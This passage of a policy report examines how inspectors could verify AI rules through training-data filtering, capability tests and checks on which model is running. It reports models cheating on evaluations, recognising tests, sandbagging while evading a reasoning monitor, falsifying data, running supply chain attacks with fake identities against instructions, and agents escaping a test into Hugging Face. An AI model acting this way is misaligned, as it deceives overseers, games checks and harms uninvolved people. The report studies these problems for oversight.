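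A proof of the entire training run could rule out additions to that run, but it would be far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an older image-recognition model. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about half a year to prove, and training steps in a large language model involve far more computation. Liang and colleagues instead prove only how well the finished model performs on text that the inspector chooses. This is much faster, but it is evidence about the model's capabilities rather than its training data.

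An inspector also cannot reliably recover the data from the finished model. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), attempts to infer whether a model was trained on particular records are fundamentally limited. Compute accounting could rule out large amounts of extra training, but not the small amount that may be enough to add a dangerous skill.

### Does missing data mean a missing skill?

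O'Brien and colleagues tested how much an inspector could learn about a finished model by establishing that its developer had removed all dangerous biology from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two suspicious terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

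O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect using a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model could get 46% of the original questions right just by choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On another version, which prevented models from comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

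It was also hard to put the knowledge back into the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after it was learned.

How reassuring data filtering is depends on what an attacker lacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of compute. O'Brien and colleagues agree that fine-tuning is cheap, but expect good data to be the bottleneck. The question set and papers they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The need for such data might stop a lone novice, but it is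 unlikely to stop a state with its own biologists.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question, the models did well. The researchers note that someone who can find the right document may not need the model's help. But their test used one abstract per question, so it does not show how much a filtered model could help someone combine many papers.

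A model can also learn from the small amounts of text a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They therefore compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about a thirtieth for document filtering. An inspector who confirms that a developer used a filter still needs to know whether it removed whole documents or individual tokens.

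Filtering can also have uneven effects within one subject. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein-sequence models. Their largest model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but most of the decline came from retroviruses. Performance barely changed for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins cost about $80 and restored the lost performance.

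Some newer methods make a skill harder to restore, but they also weaken the connection between the data and the skill. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to restore the skill after training in reverse as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to one part of the network and then deletes that part. It works better than filtering when the developer has mislabelled some data. But as Maiwald and colleagues observe, a developer can keep both versions of such a model, one with the skill and one without. The same data and training code would be consistent with either version.

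If a model has a skill that its declared data should not have taught, the inspector has reason to suspect undeclared data, though stray fragments of relevant text in the declared data could also explain it. *Bergson* (2026), software for tracing what a model learned back to its training data, might help distinguish the two. In one test, its developers taught biology to one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models and scored how much each token had contributed. Removing tokens according to these scores raised the model's loss on biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random removal. But this test used 130 million tokens of known fine-tuning data, and tracing a skill through trillions of tokens is much harder.

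### Biological sequences as a separate category

The revoked US order set a lower reporting threshold for biological-sequence models, so the duty to report depended partly on the type of data. Hickey interprets this as recognition that skill in biology is especially risky. To apply the rule, an inspector has to know how many operations the developer used and what share of the data consists of sequences, because a chip count alone cannot show which threshold applies.

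The lower threshold could still miss useful models. By the standard formula, the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment took about 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train, or 6% of the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold. Restoring its skill with viral proteins took at most another 0.4% of that. Regulators could tell from the data type which models to look at, but not how much compute a worrying model would need.

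### Fine-tuning data as evidence of purpose

Hickey considers data hard to classify as civilian or military, but he expects fine-tuning data to reveal more about a model's purpose than broad pre-training text does. A model might learn to recognise objects in general during pre-training, then learn to spot the movements of an adversary's missiles from a small set of satellite images. If those images are labelled by type of missile launcher, the purpose is fairly clear. Delivery records would be much weaker evidence, since either a supermarket or an army could use them.

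Fine-tuning data is also easy to leave out of a declaration. The 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used would be about 0.002% of a 15-trillion-token training run. Fine-tuning their model took about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or nine hours on a single H100 at 40% utilisation. A developer could do this after the inspector left, on far fewer chips than the draft treaty would require it to register. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing for this reason. Inspectors might be able to verify a rule that covers 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it.

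A suspicious fine-tuning set can be strong evidence of a forbidden purpose, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of innocence. Whistleblowers are also less help with fine-tuning than with a large training run, because the project may involve only a few people.

### What inspection of data costs

Training datasets are far too large for people to read. If four tokens make about three words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 14,000 years of full-time work to get through the 550 billion tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. Random samples help little when dangerous material is rare. If 24,000 of 400 million documents were dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them more than half the time.

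Software can search the whole collection. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, using less than 1% of the compute they used for training. But inspectors would have to accept the software's errors, and a developer who knew the search terms could disguise the text. A list of the most dangerous documents would also be useful to an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they removed.

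Developers have reasons to refuse Choi and colleagues' method, which requires them to disclose their data, code and weights. Together, these would let a competitor or rival state copy the model. The data may also contain medical records or private messages, and could give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. Even a national regulator that keeps trade secrets confidential may be unable or unwilling to protect a company that copied books illegally. Rival states would need ways to check the records without taking them away.

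## What can capability tests prove?

Capability tests give an inspector more direct evidence of what a model can do than compute and training data do. The tester assigns the finished model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and records whether it succeeds.

Passing a capability test is stronger evidence than failing one. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can do so at least under the conditions of that test. But a failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the tester gave it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of its Astra model, calls the results "a lower bound on potential capabilities."

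A rule against dangerous capabilities usually sets a ceiling, which capability tests are awkward for verifying. If a model exceeds the ceiling in a test, the inspector has found a violation, but if it stays below, the inspector has not established compliance. The reverse is true of a chip count, which can prove compliance with a compute cap because a developer with too few chips could not have exceeded it. However, a compute cap is less closely tied to the risk.

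### What a hundred failures show

If a model fails all 100 independent tries at a task, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3%. A model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 tries only about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05).

Even a much lower success rate can be dangerous in a widely used model. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will fail every try in a 100-try test about nine times in ten, yet it will succeed about 1,000 times in a million attempts. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

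| Tries, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate | Cost at $168 a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 220,000 | $2,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | $17,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | $168,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $504,000 |

The price in the last column comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built as its hardest hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per try would pay about $168,000 for each success, which many governments and some criminals could afford. Hackers can also tell quickly whether an attempt has worked and discard the failures. A very low success rate is less useful in biology,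 because someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether an attempt has worked.

The upper bound applies only to the test the model failed and to the effort the tester made. If all 100 tries use the same unsuitable tool, they may all fail for the same reason, and more tries with that tool will not reveal the problem.

Successful runs also provide limited evidence. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. By the same arithmetic, its true success rate on that network is almost certainly above 78%. But the network was small, had no security staff watching it, and ran with some Windows protections switched off. A mistake in its router also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Infosecurity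 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test therefore establishes a minimum level of skill on one practice network, and applying that minimum to a real company requires further argument.

### How the tester's choices decide the verdict

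Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's best performance. It includes the instructions and tools the tester provides and the amount of computing the model may use. In an earlier 32-step simulated attack, AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised their budget, up to 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. Its fastest run cost about $50, which suggests it used roughly 22 million. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens, as AISI had done with some older models, might well have recorded no successes.

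The software around the model, known as a harness, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness.

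ARC Prize publishes both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so its scores suit comparisons. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models and comes closer to showing Astra's best performance. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

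An inspector enforcing a ceiling would want the higher score, because an attacker can also choose the best harness. Finding that harness may require the developer's help. OpenAI had good reason to publicise the settings that raised Sol's results, as it did in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Under a ceiling, however, a high score would stop the release, so a developer would have a strong reason to keep such settings to itself.

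The tester must also decide what counts as a success. METR, a research organisation that tests models, measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A time horizon of ten hours means the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

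| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A rule banning models with a horizon above 50 hours would allow Sol by the first estimate and ban it by the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Each treatment is defensible. A model that exploits a flaw in the test hasn't shown that it can do the assigned work, but finding the flaw is itself a skill, and one that matters if the rule is about hacking.

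METR considered none of its estimates robust, but it still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly because of test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after the review, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. An inspector who could not trust the developer would need more independence than METR had and would have to run their own tests.

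Cheating is common in other tests too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating in all five models it examined on hacking tasks, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Memory can also inflate a score. On one task in a test of known browser flaws, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On a protein test, some intermediate versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software.

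Refusals can lower a score. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. Counting those refusals as correct raises the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refusals from its calculations, which would give about 86%. The model's safety training thus kept its score below the expert baseline, and someone who removed that training might recover the knowledge it hid.

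### Tests that models recognise

An inspector also has to consider whether a model performs differently because it is being tested. In the reasoning it writes before acting, a model sometimes mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found such remarks in 41% of Astra's samples, compared with 28% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, it found them in 51%.

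In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo did not treat the lower rate as substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour. Astra mentioned testing in its reasoning more often than the older model available for comparison did, and Apollo had only three days for its work.

OpenAI replayed about 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to AI models, and found remarks about testing in 9.6% of Astra's replies and 2.8% of Sol's. When it excluded every task where either model's reasoning contained such remarks, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but the exclusion would miss any task where a model suspected a test without writing that down.

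Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In a simulated hacking test by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted area, and its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be a simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real company. More realistic tests might solve this, but they are hard to build. In another experiment, AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

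Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is more serious for a capability ceiling because it can hide the skill that the rule forbids. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, their accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read the models' reasoning still detected nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's, and none of Astra's on a programming test. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

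Astra underperformed when instructed to, and OpenAI's results do not show that it does so on its own. That is reassuring if the developer is honest. A dishonest developer could give its model the same instruction before an inspection, or train it to behave that way. An inspector who controls the instructions can remove such an instruction, but trained behavior may remain in the weights. AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging in 2025, before Astra, but OpenAI's results show that its monitors were not good enough a year later.

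After its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer signs of trouble, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Astra, released about two months later, showed fewer signs of trouble and revealed less in its reasoning. Better training would explain why there were fewer signs of trouble, but an inspector could not easily rule out that Astra had learned to avoid detection.

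### Why developers write "cannot rule out"

Developers have to decide how to treat a model before these problems are solved. Several companies set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest threshold for hacking.

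The phrase makes sense because failing a test is weaker evidence of inability than passing is of capability. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was capable enough to cross the threshold, but it also had no convincing argument that Astra wasn't. A developer that wants to avoid the strongest safeguards has to argue that its model lacks the capability, which AISI calls an inability argument. Failed tests support that argument only if a capable model would be unlikely to fail them by accident. This becomes difficult to show as models get closer to a threshold, so the cautious choice is to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

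A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. By early September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In a laboratory, Astra had found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found flaws in the core of a well-protected operating system and used one to gain privileges it should not have had.

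Outside tests gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on the easy challenges in its main test rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These failures are compatible with OpenAI's successes, since a model that can break into one system may fail at another. They also show how much judgement the threshold requires, because OpenAI had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened."

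OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra exceeded the company's guideline scores in three of its four tests for High. Two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, and noted that studies of people working in laboratories might change its conclusion.

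Astra scored below every guideline in the four tests for Critical, and OpenAI relied on those failures to conclude that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. It reduced one source of error by also testing a version of the model without the usual refusals. But the tests measure related skills, such as predicting whether an altered virus shell will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.53 on that task, against a guideline of 0.60. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set most of the other guidelines, and acknowledges that they were difficult to choose. A rival state might reasonably refuse to accept such a narrow margin, because elicitation could raise the score and the developer chose the limit.

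### From a test score to a person in a laboratory

Astra scored 56% on 322 virology questions, while 36 human experts averaged 22%. The example rule from the start, which bans any model that outscores the average virologist, would have kept Astra off the market. Whether the ban would have prevented any harm depends on how much such knowledge helps someone who wants to cause it.

The trial by Hong and colleagues examined this more directly. Novices with mid-2025 models completed the core laboratory procedures no more often than those with only the internet (5.2% against 6.6%). Like a model's failure in a test, this result does not prove that there is no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and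 a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The models appeared more useful when the researchers measured partial progress. Novices who had them were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of the novices with models, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without, and those with models took about six days less. Neither group did well at assembling DNA. Models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice such errors.

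Hong and colleagues suggest that the usual tests may exaggerate the danger because experts write the questions, and experts can phrase them precisely and recognise bad answers. The novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. But the trial may have underestimated what the models could contribute. The novices had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker might use the models better, and newer models might make fewer mistakes.

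A trial on people measures the risk behind a rule about novices much more directly than a set of questions does, but it is too slow to run before each release. The laboratory work took eight weeks, during which two developers released new models, and the results appeared six months later. An inspector could use occasional trials to learn how test scores relate to the help novices actually get, then rely on scores between trials. The inspector would have to measure that relationship again as models and their users improved.

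### The same skill for attack and defence

To repair a program, a security engineer must first find the flaws an attacker would look for, and often has to write a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had the same model write reports and fixes for their maintainers. AISI has also used advanced models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform. A successful test therefore shows that a model can carry out attacks, but not why the developer built it or what a user will do with it.

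OpenAI responds by limiting who may use the skill. Under standard access, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write an attack that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% for defenders OpenAI had approved. OpenAI has to infer users' purposes from their identity and conduct, and it recognises that an attacker might take over an approved account.

Like any general limit, a ceiling on hacking skill would also restrict permitted uses, in this case the work of defenders. This drawback is greater in hacking than in some areas of biology, since every organisation with a computer network has a use for better defence. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a test makes it easier to establish how capable a model is, but does not make military and civilian models easier to distinguish. If a rival's model passed every hacking test, a state would still not know whether the rival was preparing to defend its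 own power stations or to attack someone else's.

### The model without its safeguards

Capability tests often examine a version of a model that the public cannot use. Before Astra's release, AISI tested it without its cyber classifiers, which are programs that detect and block forbidden hacking. AISI says it switches such filters off, as a trusted partner of the developers, to measure a model's underlying capabilities, and that the public does not get models in this form. The Zero Energy results also come from models without their safeguards.

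One AISI test, also described as simulated throughout, gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack, slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers, who were not part of the exercise.

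This test measured what Astra tends to do as well as what it can do, and such tendencies depend heavily on instructions. In a version of the test that OpenAI reports, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. An inspector could honestly report a rate of 12% or 0.4%, depending on how the instructions were worded, though either result would show that the model had the skill.

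Whether to test the bare model or the complete system depends on the rule. If the rule concerns models that a thief could steal or a developer might publish, the inspector should test the bare model, because whoever has the weights can run them without the developer's filters. If the rule concerns what the public can obtain from a website, the inspector should test the system with its safeguards on. Safeguards can block a skill without removing it, so the public may be unable to use a skill that the bare model has, and a low score for the system does not show that the model lacks it.

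Tests of safeguards can prove that someone can get past them, but not that nobody can. OpenAI had four private companies attack Astra's safeguards, and none found a method that met its criteria for a serious breach. OpenAI's own searches did find new methods, which it then blocked. It expects that there will always be some methods that work across many forbidden requests, and aims to make them hard to find. In SecureBio's test, the protected system refused 83% of the biological requests that it should have refused and allowed 95% of the harmless ones. The 17% that it failed to refuse were not all equally dangerous, but the result shows that filters reduce access to a skill without removing it.

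### Capabilities as the object of inspection

The best reason to inspect capabilities is that they are closer to the risk than chips or data. A regulator worried about hacking can test a model's ability to hack, while a compute figure gives only a general idea of how strong the model may be. Tests also work regardless of how the developer made the model. A small model trained on a larger one's answers, or a model with a better algorithm, may stay below a compute cap, but a test can still measure what it can do. Testers can often work without seeing the training data or code, which developers guard closely.

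Tests of the leading models can also give some warning about models that anyone can download. AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Defenders can therefore use a dangerous result in a closed model to estimate how long they have before a similar skill becomes available without a company's filters.

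The main drawback of capability tests for a treaty is that an inspector can't test a model until it exists, and by then somebody may have stolen it or put it to use inside the company. Compute limits, by contrast, can in principle stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model. Tests also can't reveal a model in a hidden data centre, and even with a declared model, the inspector has to establish that the tested weights are the ones in use.

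Good tests can take months to build, and models may soon solve them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Two models released that year solved it. Testing dangerous skills can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The same month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations.

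Even a well-funded inspector can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. AISI based its supply chain test on earlier incidents and considers finding new kinds of failure an urgent, unsolved problem. An inspector can therefore prove that a model is too dangerous under a given rule, but testing harder can only make its safety more plausible. The parties would have to agree in advance how much effort is enough before the inspector accepts a low score, because afterwards the developer will want to stop and its rival will want another test.

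## Can an inspector tell what the chips are doing and which model is running?

The chips that train a model can also run it for customers, so an inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre still needs to find out what jobs they did before deciding whether the owner kept within a training cap. Capability tests require similar evidence about which model is running. If a developer hands over one set of weights for testing and serves another to the public, the test score doesn't describe the model people use. Likewise, answers that an inspector collects from a system in use don't show what other users receive if their answers come from a different model.

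In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya considers totals, such as the compute used for training and for inference, too coarse for an agreement between rival states. Such an agreement might, for example, allow developers to run only approved models, even inside their own companies. A developer could break that rule without changing the totals much, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every job.

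### Running a sample again

Recomputation provides such evidence without an inspector having to watch the chips at work. The data centre's operator keeps a record of each job, including the input, the output, the model and the settings. It puts each record through a hash function and gives the inspector the resulting codes, but not the records. Any change to a record would change its code, so the operator can't later pass off an altered record as the original.

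The inspector draws a random sample only after that, because an operator that knew in advance which jobs the inspector would check could do those honestly and cheat on the rest. The operator supplies the chosen records to trusted machines, which confirm that the records match the codes, rerun the jobs and compare the results with the recorded ones.

Checking an answer takes less computation than producing it. A language model writes one token at a time, but the checking machine already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens together. A check can therefore take about 1% of the computation used for the original inference. Training is harder to check because the machine needs the exact state of the model before each sampled step, as in the method of Choi and colleagues.

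If a share *f* of the declared work is false and the inspector checks *n* randomly chosen pieces of it, the chance of finding at least one false piece is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1% false work and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

| Share of declared work that is false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a case | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 |
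| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so 300 work as well for a billion jobs as for a million. But a small share of a large data centre may be a lot of computing. One per cent of a million H100s, working for a year at 40% utilisation, could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, enough to break a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>. An inspector of such a site would want to detect much smaller shares. The inspector must also sample records in proportion to the chip time they cover. If each record had the same chance of selection, an operator could hide a long training run in one record among millions.

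Cankaya argues that these odds favour the inspector when the operator wants to cheat in secret, because the inspector needs to find only one false record. But the sample can't include a job that the operator never recorded. Inspectors have to look for hidden chips by other means. To cover unrecorded jobs on known chips, they need to account for all the chips' time or everything the chips send out.

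### Why honest reruns disagree

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

AI chips may do the same calculations in a different order depending on their design and on how many other requests they are processing. The resulting differences are usually too small to affect the next token. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a small difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In that case, simply comparing the two texts would wrongly suggest that an honest operator had cheated.

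Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of operations. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that got identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip this way. Some developers already train models with software that gives repeatable results. DeepSeek describes the resulting slowdown as minimal, and the AI company Thinking Machines puts it at 5%.

If some variation remains, the inspector needs a limit on how much to accept. The checking machine can read the recorded answer and calculate how likely the approved model was to choose each token. To set the limit, the two sides could rerun many honest jobs on different chips and measure the disagreements. They could then test known frauds, such as answers from a smaller model, and look for a limit that separates them from the honest jobs.

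The tolerance has to produce very few false alarms, because inspectors run many checks. If one honest rerun in 1,000 fails, an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. If one in 100,000 fails, the chance falls to 0.3%.

A generous tolerance lets the operator hide information in its answers. If the operator can replace one token in every 100 and still pass, the choice of which token to replace can carry up to 6.6 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 100). A service that produces 10 billion tokens a day could then send out about 80 megabytes of hidden data daily. At that rate, sending a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 30 years, so the leak is much too slow to support a large secret training run, though it could carry a short message.

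Inspectors also can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. Cankaya notes that it could result from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. If operators can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, inspections deter cheating less. The draft therefore proposes that the parties test the system beforehand to learn its usual errors and agree on how much more the operator must disclose when a mismatch persists.

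### Sealed chips, proofs and questions from outside

An inspector doesn't need to rerun the job if the chip has a trusted execution environment. This sealed part of the chip calculates a code for the program it has loaded and signs the code with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature almost immediately, without seeing the data. If the code also covers the weights, the inspector can compare it with the code of the tested model.

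*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) sets out two approaches to "verifiable confidential computing", which aims to let outsiders check a claim about a computation while its contents stay secret. The Oxford report starts from pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already do this on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. For extremely sensitive work, it expects states to have to invest seriously in data centre security and verification equipment. Harack argues that such investments can also affect which agreements become politically possible.

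Cankaya would not let an agreement between rivals depend on a sealed chip. Neither side is likely to believe that a commercial manufacturer can resist a foreign government or its own. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A national regulator has an easier task because it may trust Nvidia even if it doesn't trust the company that bought the chips.

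Zero-knowledge proofs let an inspector check a computation mathematically instead of trusting the chip that ran it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that can prove that a particular model generated a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic built it with collaborators at two universities and the cryptography company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

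The operator first takes about 39 minutes to prepare a commitment to the weights, which covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proof, however, takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with ordinary software, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

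Proving every request would take too much GPU time, but an inspector needs proofs for only a sample. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the GPU time, and the odds of detection would be the same as for recomputation. The operator would have to commit to all its requests before learning which ones to prove.

It is less clear whether existing services could use these proofs. FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while most services use decimal numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. Such mismatches can occur without anyone substituting a different model, so a service would have to adopt the whole-number version or accept a looser check, which gives weaker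 assurance. The code is also an unmaintained research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

An outside inspector with only a customer's account can put the same questions to the public system and the tested model, then check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the tested model answers 80% of a large set of questions correctly, and the company has replaced it with one that answers 60% correctly. With about 80 questions to each model, the inspector would have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the replacement answers 75% correctly, the inspector needs about 1,100 questions to each.

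These tests cost little more than the answers themselves and need no special hardware. They suit a regulator or customer who suspects that a company has quietly switched to a cheaper model. An inspector who asks questions from an ordinary account may still be recognised by the company, and can't test its internal models. A change in the answers also doesn't prove that the weights changed, since the company may have altered the model's instructions or filters.

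Conversely, matching weights don't prove that the public gets the system the inspector tested. As with Astra, the software around a model affects how well it performs and which requests it answers. Cankaya therefore includes this software among the things developers should have to commit to.

### A design for states that trust none of each other's chips

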